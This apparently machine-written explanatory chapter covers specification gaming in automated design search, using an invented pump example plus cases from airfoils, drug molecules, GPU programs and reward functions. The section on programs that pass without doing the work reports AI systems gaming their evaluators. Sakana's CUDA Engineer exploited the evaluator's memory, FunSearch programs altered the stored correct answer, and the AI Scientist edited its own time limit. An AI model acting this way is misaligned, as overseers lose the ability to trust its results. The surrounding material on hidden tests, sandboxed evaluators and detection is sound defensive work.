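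In an invented example, an airfoil has a drag of 100 units at every speed. The search minimises the average of its drag at 0.70 and 0.74 times the speed of sound. The new shape has a drag of 90 at both of those speeds, but 104 at 0.71 and 0.73, and 112 at 0.72. The merit has improved by 10 per cent, but the average drag over the five speeds is still 100.

Drela (1998) showed this effect with real airfoil calculations in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*. The optimised shapes performed well at the sampled conditions but worse away from them, and their surfaces could develop small bumps that each helped at one condition. When a search can adjust many points on the surface but samples few conditions, it has enough freedom to give each condition its own feature.

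Sampling more conditions can fix this, as can describing the surface with fewer adjustable numbers so that it can't form small bumps, and the two can be combined. More conditions require more simulations per candidate, and fewer adjustable numbers may rule out some good shapes. Adding another drag threshold at 0.72 would fix the invented airfoil but could move the problem to 0.71 and 0.73. In *Generative Optimization*, Regenwetter, Picard and colleagues (2024) raise the same difficulty for wind turbine blades, asking how a fixed objective could capture efficiency when weather and operating conditions vary continuously.

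### Molecules that nobody can make

In drug design, a search looks for molecules that score well on predicted biological activity and other properties. The score may leave out whether a molecule is stable and whether a chemist could make it. The predictions also come from limited data, so the search favors molecules whose scores are inflated by prediction errors.

Renz and colleagues (2019) tested the second problem with public data on three proteins. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that Renz's team split each set of molecules in half. They trained two programs, differing only in their random starting point, on the first half to predict which molecules were active, and a third on the second half. A search then maximised the score from one of the programs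 trained on the first half, and the remaining two programs served as controls. The maximised score rose steadily, while the control scores stayed much lower and sometimes fell.

Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had exploited quirks of one prediction program. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising, which requires holding back a large part of the data.

Langevin and colleagues objected that the three programs might have disagreed before any search took place. They set aside a tenth of the molecules in each data set, added close variants and scored them all with the three programs. For one protein, even the molecules that the first program scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the control trained on other data. The gap during the search was no larger than expected from this earlier disagreement. When Langevin and colleagues built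 two new tasks on which the programs agreed better, the failure did not appear.

On this account, the fault lies in the predictions rather than the search, but a team that trusted the high score would be disappointed either way. Such a gap is also consistent with the optimiser's curse, which affects picking the best molecule from a fixed list as much as searching for new ones. Each data set had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active, so large errors are likely. If the predictions are the weak point, more and better data will help more than a gentler search. Langevin and colleagues add that their result doesn't prove that searches never exploit such quirks, and that the generated molecules still tended to be unstable, impossible to make or built from very uncommon fragments.

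*GuacaMol* (2018), an early benchmark, showed that measuring compound quality could reverse the choice between search methods. A method that evolves molecules by recombining their parts earned the highest scores. A neural network trained on existing molecules scored slightly lower, but considerably more of its compounds passed a set of quality filters. The paper suggests that the network had learned what molecules normally look like. Such a network can meet some unwritten requirements because the molecules it learned from already met them.

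### Three ways to keep molecules makeable

One repair adds the missing property to the score. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) multiplies the objective by an estimate of how easy a molecule is to make, and describes some cases where this succeeded. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) includes in the score whether a planning program can find a sequence of reactions that produces the molecule. It multiplies this with the other scores, as in the desirability rule, and reports that a search can raise the product with 1,000 evaluations, while the work it is compared with used 400,000.

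Another repair builds the requirement into the search by generating every candidate from a set of permitted reactions. *Efficient and Programmable Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2025) uses this approach to try to guarantee that its molecules can be made. The guarantee depends on the reaction rules, since a reaction that looks possible on paper can fail in a laboratory. The paper notes that some earlier methods cover only part of the space of makeable molecules, and a search can't find a good molecule outside the part it covers.

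A team can also repair molecules after the search. *DBMol* (2026) optionally replaces each molecule with a similar one that known kinds of reaction can produce, then checks whether the predicted binding to the target protein survives the change. *SynCraft* (2025) uses a language model to propose small edits to molecules that are hard to make. Such repairs leave the search unchanged, but the repaired molecule may lose the property the search was meant to find. In the pump example, the equivalent repair would be to thicken D's wall to 1.0 millimetre after the search, which would add about 180 grams on the earlier figures.

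These methods have made the requirement much easier to include, but *Navigating Route Latent Space for Synthesizable Molecular Design* (2026) reports that many high-performing methods still ignore synthesis when they search, and that chemists can't make a large fraction of the resulting molecules. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) still lists exploitation of the reward as a risk for programs that learn from a reward set by the user.

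### Programs that pass without doing the work

Automated search is also commonly used to find programs for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. A candidate program has to give the right output and run as fast as possible, so the usual merit function is a correctness gate followed by a speed score. This resembles the gate Li and colleagues recommended. It prevents a fast but incorrect program from winning as long as the correctness test is sound.

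A specification can require the right output without requiring the candidate to compute it. Suppose the evaluator works out the correct answer, leaves it in memory, runs the candidate and compares its output with that answer. A candidate that copies the answer from memory passes the test, and it is extremely fast because it calculates nothing. In 2025, Sakana AI acknowledged a failure of this kind in its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster GPU programs. The search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

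Dharna and colleagues collected similar accounts from people who built other program-writing systems. Alex Novikov worked on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. Novikov reported programs that changed their own input data, returned the wrong type of number or triggered special cases in the scoring code. One program located the evaluator's stored correct answer and changed it to be easier to match. The AI Scientist, which writes and runs its own experiments, reached a two-hour time limit and edited the limit instead of making its code faster.

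Changing the weights would not fix these failures, because the candidate can access the evaluator. The evaluator should run separately, with its memory protected from being read or changed by the candidate, and should compute the correct answer only after the candidate has finished. Fresh inputs of different sizes make it harder for the candidate to return a stored answer. The candidate should not have access to the timer or its limit either.

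The evaluator can also automatically reject run times that are physically impossible. A program that has to read one gigabyte of data from memory that transfers 1,000 gigabytes a second needs at least a millisecond. If its recorded time is 0.01 milliseconds, it hasn't read all the data, whatever its output looks like.

A similar separation worked for ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. The first model had begun to add comments that described simple programs as needing complex skills, and the second model's labels followed those comments. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

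### Exploit or discovery?

A team that rejects every unexpected design will also reject discoveries. Dharna and colleagues describe a discovery from the physicist Mario Krenn, who wrote a program in 2014 that assembled virtual experiments from laboratory optical equipment. He wanted photons with complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link in which the properties of several particles depend on each other. He gave the program two crystals. Each could produce a pair of photons linked in three ways, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement.

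A week later the program had found an arrangement with 10. This was impossible under Krenn's assumptions, and someone used to reward hacking might have looked for a fault in the simulator. After several days of discussion with his doctoral supervisor, Krenn realized that he had wrongly assumed each crystal would produce one pair. The program had arranged the paths so that all the photons came from one crystal or all from the other, with no way to tell which, and this uncertainty supplied the extra dimension.

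The arrangement resembled a technique from an early 1990s experiment that Krenn had not known about. He and his colleagues figured out why it worked, extended it to other cases by hand and discovered a connection with graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Other groups have since observed some of the resulting predictions in real experiments.

Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the fusion project of Degrave and colleagues, recalled in an interview that an early controller held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. It did so by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again. The team then trained a new controller that could not use those coils.

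Both results surprised experts, and both achieved what their scores indicated. Krenn stopped believing in the limit his program had broken once he understood the arrangement. The physicists also came to understand how the fusion controller worked, but they still held to the requirement it had broken. Testing whether the results were real would therefore not have been enough to tell the two cases apart. Someone also had to work out how each one succeeded and decide whether the rule it broke was still worth keeping.

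The same question applies to the minimum wall thickness. A threshold of 1.0 millimetre rejects D, but it would also reject a pump whose 0.2-millimetre wall was made from an alloy strong enough to hold. The team needs a wall that doesn't crack. If the specification requires the pump to withstand twice its working pressure, D fails and the pump with the stronger wall can pass. But the team would then have to calculate the stress in every candidate using a simulation, which can have errors.

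## Checking a specification before the search

Before running a search, the pump team can test its merit function on designs it already understands. The team can do the easiest checks by hand in a few minutes, while the most demanding ones need trial searches or finished pumps. It makes sense to start with the easy checks and repair the specification as soon as it fails one.

### Ranking known designs by hand

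The team ranks a few known designs by preference before calculating their merits. Suppose it prefers pump A to pumps B and C. The equal-weight sum gets both comparisons wrong, so the team can discard it at once.

Knox and colleagues applied this check to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked, which nearly everyone would prefer. They surveyed 19 publications and examined 10 closely, and for 9 of those they could estimate the total reward for each trip. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. They did not calculate totals for the publications outside the ten, but their reading suggested a similar proportion.

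It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns one point for every 100 metres and loses 20 points for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip, it earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car earns nothing.

With a longer list of designs, the team can summarise the agreement in one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the trajectory alignment coefficient, which is the score that some of the practitioners saw in the later moon-landing experiment. It compares people's preferences between pairs of behaviours with the order that a reward gives them:

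$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the people put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y$ is the number that only the people tie. A coefficient of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. The table gives the coefficient for the invented pumps, first with the preferences for A over B and C, then with a preference for A over D added.

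| Merit function (invented pumps) | Coefficient without D | Coefficient with D |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | −1 | −1 |
| Flow margin minus 1 × total shortfall | 0 | −0.33 |
| Flow margin minus 4 × total shortfall | 1 | 0.33 |
| Smallest margin | 1 | 0.33 |
| Smallest margin, with the wall threshold added | 1 | 1 |

Without D on the list, three of the formulas look perfect, but two of them would lead the search to a pump that cracks. The check catches a fault only if the list includes a design that benefits from it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend comparing behaviours that differ in kind, and produced their own examples using programs partly trained on different rewards. The pump team could add some deliberately absurd designs to its list.

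The coefficient also treats every mistake as equally serious. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that drives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes 10 per cent of the time earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. These four options make six pairs, and the reward ranks the other five correctly. Its coefficient is therefore (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, the same as if its one mistake had been minor.

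Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs and compared pairs of rewards for the food-and-water game that Booth and colleagues had used. With only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the reward that trained better programs 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and a plot of the disagreements raised it to 95 per cent.

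The "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so the coefficient contained good information about the right answer. A real expert would be less consistent, and the study did not count the time an expert would need to make the ranking. A short ranking may be enough, though, since coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200 in this small game.

### Maximising one term at a time

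Next, the team asks, for each term, which design would score highest if only that term counted. The quietest pump is one that is switched off, the pump with the highest flow has a very large motor, and the lightest uses almost no material. The team then checks whether the specification rules out each of these. The flow threshold rules out the switched-off pump, and the mass threshold rules out the very large motor. Nothing rules out a pump with foil-thin walls, as long as it can still move water in the simulation.

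This check takes a few minutes and reveals the missing wall threshold before anyone has seen D. It might also have helped with the merging traffic that Pan and colleagues simulated, because someone who asked how to get the highest average speed on a highway might have thought of closing the ramp.

The question is less useful for finding faults that depend on several terms at once or on the simulator. If the simulation wrongly treats thin walls as quiet, imagining the quietest pump won't reveal the error.

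### The price of a failed threshold

The team can also calculate how much of one term offsets a failure in another. Suppose the merit is the flow margin minus 4 times the total shortfall. At 75 decibels, the noise shortfall of 0.25 lowers the merit by 1.00, which an extra 10 litres a minute would offset. B scores slightly less than A's 0.10, but a pump as loud as B that moved 22 litres a minute would score 0.20.

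Whether this matters depends on which pumps the search can find. If it could find one that moves 30 litres a minute, with a flow margin of 2.00, the penalty weight would have to exceed (2.00 − 0.10) / 0.25 = 7.6 to keep a 75-decibel version below A, and 19 to keep a 66-decibel version below A. Comparing only the four known pumps would not have shown this.

Knox and colleagues used a similar calculation to find how many safe trips make up for a crash. They looked for the probability $p$ of a safe trip at which a reward $G$ is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

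$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{safe trip}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With the rewards of 10, 0 and −50 from the driving example, $p$ is 5/6, so an agent maximising this reward would accept up to one crash for every five safe trips. If a trip is 10 kilometres and a crash happens halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. A team that wanted at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes would have to set the crash reward to about −100,000.

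Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, so real-world safety is not a fair standard for it. The calculations also leave out the discounting of later rewards, which nearly all the publications used in training.

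A realistic crash penalty could teach an unskilled program never to move, a risk Knox and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the program improves. Either way, the final reward still reflects how much risk the designers would accept.

### A priority rule that reverses itself

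A formula can fail this check even if its designers meant to give some requirements strict priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a small language model trained to write research proposals. Another language model scores each proposal 0 or 1 on each of nine checklist items. The five primary items are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, a plan for risks and a sound method. The four secondary items are layout, writing, innovation and length.

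If $P$ is the number of primary items that a proposal meets and $S$ is the number of secondary items, the published reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4,\\ P+S & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The stated purpose is to stop secondary items from diluting the reward once a proposal meets nearly all the primary ones. But the formula removes the points for secondary items without replacing them.

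| Primary items met | Reward with no secondary items | Reward with all four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A proposal that meets all nine items earns a reward of 5, while one that fails two primary items can earn 7. If a proposal meets three primary items and at least two secondary ones, meeting a fourth primary item lowers its reward. $P$ and $S$ have only 30 possible combinations, so a short spreadsheet is enough to find this reversal.

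The reversal's effect on training is less clear, assuming that the training code follows the printed formula. In the published tests, the trained model's first drafts met an average of about 1.5 primary items. A proposal needs a clear problem or a plan for risks to meet four primary items. The judge found a clear problem in only 6 per cent of first drafts and a plan for risks in only 3 per cent, so at most 9 per cent could have met four. For nearly all the rest, the reward would have been a plain count of how many of the nine items they met.

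Revised drafts came closer to the reversal, averaging about 3.2 primary and 2.6 secondary items. A draft that meets three of each earns 6, but meeting one more primary item would lower its reward to 4. After revision, the model still improved on its untrained version in all five primary items, so the fault did not stop it from learning, though it may have limited how much it improved.

A simple repair is to make each primary item worth more than all the secondary items together, for example with $r = 5P + S$. A proposal that meets all five primary items then earns at least 25, and one that meets three earns at most 19.

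### Changing the weights on purpose

The team should know before the search whether a small change in a weight would change the winner. With the wall threshold added, A wins at a penalty weight of 4, but B wins if the weight is halved to 2. A still wins at 8 and at 100, so the team can choose 8 without changing the winner among these four pumps. The earlier calculation gives it a reason to raise the weight.

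This check can't reveal a missing term, so a stable choice can still be a bad one. Without the wall threshold, D ranks first however far the team raises the weight, so the team could become very confident in a pump that cracks.

### Comparing two merit functions without a search

Two people on the team may write different formulas for the same requirements. In reinforcement learning, comparing such formulas number by number can mislead, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, potential-based shaping changes the reward but leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It adds reward when a robot moves to a promising place and subtracts reward when the robot moves away, so over a long run these changes cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the robot started.

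Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores these hints. It first adjusts each reward by averages taken over many states and actions, chosen so that any hints cancel. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Choosing a pump is a single decision, so there are no hints to remove. Across the four pumps, the equal-weight sum and the smallest margin have a correlation of −0.93 and a distance of 0.98. Two engineers who had each written one of these formulas would learn immediately that they disagreed strongly about which pumps were better.

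A small distance would be less informative, since both engineers might have forgotten the wall. EPIC works best as a test when one of the rewards is known to be right, which is rare outside benchmarks. When no reward is known to be right, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by several methods and looking for clusters, because a reward that several methods produce is more likely to be correct.

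Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance between two rewards limits how much a team can lose by perfectly maximising one when it wanted the other. The limit grows with a factor $K$, which is large if the sample used for the comparison rarely includes the situations that the trained programs reach. For a uniform sample of a world with 100 states and four actions, $K$ can be as high as 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000, so the guarantee may be very weak.

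EPIC's sample can include changes of state that could never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a reward learned from data may give inaccurate values for such changes, because its training data contained none. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that Gleave and colleagues' guarantee covers only programs that maximise a reward perfectly, which real searches usually don't do.

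STARC distances also remove hints and differences of scale, but they account for which states can follow each action. Skalse and colleagues proved that these distances give both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, for any pair of policies. In their experiments, STARC distances could track that loss much more closely than EPIC did.

However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment and requires knowing how that environment behaves. Gleave and colleagues had designed EPIC to work even if the environment changes, and they noted that no distance can give a lower limit on the loss in every environment. For instance, if a robot's actions had no effect on where it went next, even opposite rewards might cause no loss. A team therefore has more reason to choose STARC if it will use its controller on one well-understood machine, but may prefer EPIC if it expects conditions to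 change.

### A short trial search

The checks so far mostly use designs that people thought of, but a search may find others. The pump team can run a small search, perhaps of a few hundred candidates with a fast simulation. Someone should then explain how each of the ten best got its score.

Knox and colleagues suggest a more precise test for behaviour that looks wrong. The designers change the behaviour just enough to remove the fault, then compare the scores before and after. For example, thickening D's wall to 1.0 millimetre adds about 180 grams and lowers its equal-weight sum from 0.45 to 0.36. The formula rewards the fault, because it gives the repaired pump a lower score even though that pump is better.

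A trial search can give a good result even when the merit function is wrong. Suppose a robot's owner wants it in the kitchen, or failing that the hall, but not in the cellar. A reward that puts the kitchen first but ranks the cellar above the hall still sends the robot to the kitchen, so the mistake shows only when the kitchen door is locked. Gleave and colleagues describe this kind of mistake and the opposite one, in which the reward is right but the learning algorithm fails to maximise it. Another reason for caution is that some of Pan and colleagues' larger networks switched suddenly to behaviour that smaller ones had not shown.

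Adjusting the formula until the trial looks good can fit the reward to one learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found. The practice is common. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving publications and learned from the researchers how the rewards in eight of them were designed, and all eight had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept such changes in two cases. Designers may adjust hints that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward if the trial teaches them something about what they want. For example, seeing D for the first time would justify adding a wall threshold, but faster learning by one algorithm would not justify raising the noise weight.

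The written specification should include more than the formula, because in reinforcement learning the best behaviour can also depend on the discount factor, the length of each time step and the conditions that end a run. Only one of the ten publications described all of these thoroughly along with its reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that self-driving car researchers gave too little attention to designing rewards.

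### Does merit predict acceptance?

The most demanding check is to put some designs through the full acceptance test and see whether those with higher merit scores do better. The result can be hard to interpret, as a long dispute over computer chips shows.

Designing a chip includes deciding where to place its large blocks, such as memories. A full evaluation of a layout is slow, because other software has to place the small components and route the wires before anyone knows the chip's speed and power use. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained a program with a faster substitute:

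$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wire length} + \lambda \times \text{congestion} + \gamma \times \text{density}.$$

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The formula does not include speed or power use. The researchers reported that the program's layouts matched or beat those of human experts on the main measures.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the method. They reported that older methods often did better and that the proxy cost correlated poorly with the final measures. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the reproduction had skipped pre-training on other chips and used far less computing power. They argued that a proxy can be useful even if it correlates only weakly with the final result. They also objected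 that the correlation study had included only layouts whose proxy cost was already low.

The last objection matters for any team that tries this check. Suppose the pump team's merit score equals a pump's true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Among varied pumps, whose true quality has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between merit and quality is 3 / √(3² + 2²) = 0.83. Among similar pumps, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.5 / √(0.5² + 2²) = 0.24. The team can therefore use the merit function to reject bad pumps, but it is a poor guide for choosing between good pumps of similar quality.

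The proxy may therefore have helped the search reach the best chip layouts even if the correlation among those layouts is low. A low correlation would still be a reason not to use the proxy to make the final choice. The pump team should test pumps from across the range of merit, including several near the top, and calculate the correlation for the top group separately. If that correlation is low, the search should return a varied group of good pumps for full testing instead of a single winner.

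This dispute is also about the training method, the computing budget and the choice of chips, so it can't show how good the proxy was. Even a high correlation can fall as a search moves into new designs, as it usually did with the faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues studied.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Some omissions will survive all these checks. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes that a program treat its written reward as evidence of what the designers wanted in the training environment, where they usually test it, rather than take it literally. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that designers are likely to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in training, judged by their true standards.

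In a common version of the formula, the probability that designers with true reward $\theta^*$ would write the reward $\tilde\theta$ is

$$p(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp\bigl(\text{true value, under } \theta^*, \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde\theta \text{ produces in training}\bigr).$$

Suppose a designer can write one of two rewards. The first sends a robot across the grass and the second sends it around. If the designer dislikes the robot walking on grass, the route across is worth 0 and the route around is worth 2, so the chance of writing the first reward is $e^0/(e^0+e^2)$, or 12 per cent. If the designer doesn't mind, the routes are worth 3 and 2, and the chance is 73 per cent. The robot initially assigns a probability of 50 per cent to the designer disliking it walking on grass. After it receives the first reward, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.12 / (0.12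 + 0.73), or 14 per cent.

Now suppose the training environment contained no lava. Both routes are worth the same whatever the designer thinks of lava, so the written reward leaves the robot as uncertain about the designer's view as it was before. If it later meets lava, a cautious robot can plan for the worst and reject a shortcut that saves 3 points but might lose 100.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world. The designer wrote the reward for a training map without lava, and the robot then had to cross a map that contained some. A robot that combined this reasoning with cautious planning had an incentive to avoid the lava, even in versions where it had no lava detector and had to reason from raw observations.

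The pump team could apply the same idea. If all its earlier pumps had walls of about 2 millimetres, its specification is no evidence that the team would accept 0.2. A cautious search would avoid such thin walls or refer them to the team. But it would also avoid the strong alloy wall that the team would have been pleased to find. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious, such as maximising the worst-case reward or comparing each state with a familiar reference point. The choice of method affects how many good ideas the search gives up. None of these methods helps if the description of a pump leaves out its wall, because the search then can't distinguish a thin wall from a thick one.

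Two sources of evidence sometimes conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice. She has asked for the shortest flight, but in the past she usually chose cheap ones. The assistant represents her request by weights of 1 on dollars and 9 on hours, and her past choices by weights of 9 on dollars and 1 on hours. It chooses the flight with the lowest weighted total.

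| Flight | Total from her request (1, 9) | Total from past choices (9, 1) | Total with weights 1, 1 | Total with weights 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 10 | 19 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 7 | 12 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 8 | 10 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 10 | 11 |

Each set of weights selects a different flight. The usual way to combine evidence from the two sources is to multiply their probabilities. If each source is confident and at least one is wrong, every possible reward gets a very low probability from one of them, and the product may be meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to become less certain instead, so it should keep all four flights as options and ask Alice before booking.

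Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for rewards that fit behaviour between what the two sources recommend. It has to balance caution against usefulness, since an assistant that treats every reward as possible can never act. In a toy environment, the method struck a good balance compared with simpler methods.

If both sources recommend the same behaviour, the method treats that as strong evidence that it is right. This saves the assistant from asking needless questions, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that it causes problems when both sources are wrong in the same way. Two engineers who disagree about the value of a decibel may both write specifications that select D, and the method would then treat their agreement as stronger evidence for the thin wall.

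## Checking the designs that the search returns

A specification can pass every check beforehand and still lead the search to a bad pump. The team can catch many such failures by watching the search as it runs and by testing the highest-scoring designs with measurements that the search never used. The team can also make the search less aggressive, but this gives up some performance.

### Watching every metric

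A search keeps whatever raises the merit, so a rising merit is not evidence that the pumps are getting better. The team should also plot each metric of the current best pump. In this invented run, the merit is the flow margin minus the total shortfall, which has a weight of 1, and every pump meets the mass threshold.

| Candidates tried | Merit of the best pump | Flow (L/min) | Noise (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
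| 1,000 | 0.20 | 12 | 59 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 15 | 66 |
| 4,000 | 0.60 | 18 | 72 |
| 8,000 | 0.75 | 20 | 75 |

By 2,000 candidates the best pump is already too loud, even though the merit column shows steady improvement. Stopping there would save three quarters of the computing time. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics model and Verma's search agent, the total reward also rose while the key metric fell. In a troubleshooting guide for such runs, Verma recommends looking at the separate reward terms first and auditing the program's behaviour.

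Some falls are harmless. A pump that goes from 55 to 59 decibels has only used up spare margin. A fall can also be measurement error. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500. If a program succeeds a quarter of the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 points with 500.

The team should also plot quantities that the merit function leaves out, including the pump's dimensions. If a wall keeps getting thinner during a run, the team should check how the thinner wall improves the merit value.

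### Designs that pile up on a limit

When the best designs gather exactly on a threshold, the threshold is limiting the search. If pumps beyond it would be unacceptable, such as a 61-decibel pump in a building that allows 60, the threshold is appropriate and needs only an allowance for errors. But if the limit was a rough guess, it deserves more thought, because the design now depends on it.

A pile-up of designs at a limit can also point to something missing from the simulation. Narayanan (2023), in *A Data-driven Recommendation Framework for Optimal Walker Designs*, searched for lighter and stronger versions of the metal walking frames that people use after an injury. In one of the best designs, the side crossbeams had shrunk to a diameter of 0.2 inches, just above the smallest tube that the validity check allowed. Narayanan suspected that the search was heading toward removing the beams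 altogether and called for further study of whether they are useful.

The beams that look unnecessary may well be. But every simulation applied the same load, 350 pounds-force down on the handles and 17.5 outwards. A beam that matters only when someone knocks the frame from the side would therefore look unnecessary too. Simulating a few other loads would help to show which beams are needed.

### Retesting the winners

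The team can start with the tests that take the least time and money, perhaps rerunning the simulation for fifty finalists, then using a more detailed simulator for ten and building two.

The first check is to rerun the simulation of the chosen design with new random seeds. Suppose the search recorded 58.0 decibels for a pump, but ten new runs average 59.7. The original reading was partly luck, as the optimiser's curse predicts, and the pump has far less margin than it seemed. If the simulator returns the same answer every time, the team can instead vary the pump's dimensions within manufacturing tolerances. In reinforcement learning, the team should also retrain the controller from several random starting points, because one good run may not be repeatable.

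A second simulator is most useful when its assumptions differ from those of the first. One that lets the wall flex would reveal D's extra noise, which the first simulator did not show because it treated the wall as rigid.

The walking-frame search depended on this kind of retest. The search needed more than 100,000 evaluations, too many to simulate, so Narayanan trained a fast predictor on about 5,000 simulated frames. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the predictor scored 0.999 for mass, 0.70 for the safety factor (how far the frame is from failing under the test load) and −4.98 for the handles' movement in one direction. Narayanan set no targets for the two handle movements it predicted worst, and checked the winning frames by direct simulation. Leaving out a badly predicted metric keeps the predictor's errors in that metric from misleading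 the search, but the search may then return designs that do badly on it, which won't be discovered until the retest.

The next check uses metrics that the team deliberately kept out of the merit function, such as the pump's temperature after an hour. For programs, the equivalent is a set of hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, is based on the idea that a program written to cheat should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Hidden tests catch many cases but not all. Some programs written to cheat failed even the visible tests, so anyone who examines only the programs that pass them will undercount the attempts.

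An engineer should then explain how each remaining pump achieves its figures, and the workshop should build more than one copy of the best.

### How a hidden metric stops being hidden

Suppose the winning pump overheats, and the team revises the specification and repeats the search and temperature measurement until a winner passes. The temperature measurements have then influenced the choice of pump, even though temperature never appeared in the merit function, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would have been the first time.

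If ten revisions of the specification each produce a bad pump, a temperature test that wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad pumps has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least one of them, assuming the test's errors are independent. The team should therefore use some hidden metrics to guide revisions and save at least one for a final test. If a pump fails that test and the team revises the specification again, the team needs a new final test.

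### Output checks for evolved programs

Google Cloud's guide to AlphaEvolve, which searches over programs, warns that the search may find inputs that make the evaluator return artificially high scores, for instance through rounding errors or leaked test data. It recommends using fixed random seeds during the search, so that each program always gets the same score, and validating the winners on held-out data afterwards. Fixed seeds should be paired with this validation because the search can overfit to them.

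| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Reject code that uses certain Python features, such as `os`, `eval` and `setattr` | Access to the system or to the evaluator |
| Confirm that the code outside the editable block is unchanged | Changes to the surrounding program |
| Run the function twice on the same input and compare the outputs | Scores that depend on chance |
| Look for run times of a few microseconds | Stored answers |
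| Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see | Programs written to suit the scorer |

None of these checks is enough alone. A program that returns a stored answer gives the same output twice, so it passes the repeat test, and only the timing or the held-out data can reveal it. The list of forbidden features doesn't include Python's `open`, which reads files, so the evaluator still has to run separately from the programs it scores.

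### Comparing behaviour with a trusted policy

A team can check a neural-network controller, which can't be read like a program, by comparing its behavior with that of a trusted controller. Pan and colleagues built a test of this approach, called Polynomaly. They took traffic and COVID controllers trained on their faulty rewards, and one researcher labelled each as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, leaving out the ambiguous ones. A detector then had to tell the two groups apart without seeing the true reward. Its reference was one trusted controller, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not outstanding results.

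While the unknown policy ran, the detectors regularly computed how likely each of the two policies was to take each action in the current situation. They measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities and summarised it over the whole run by its average or range. The table shows each detector's AUROC, which is how often it gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

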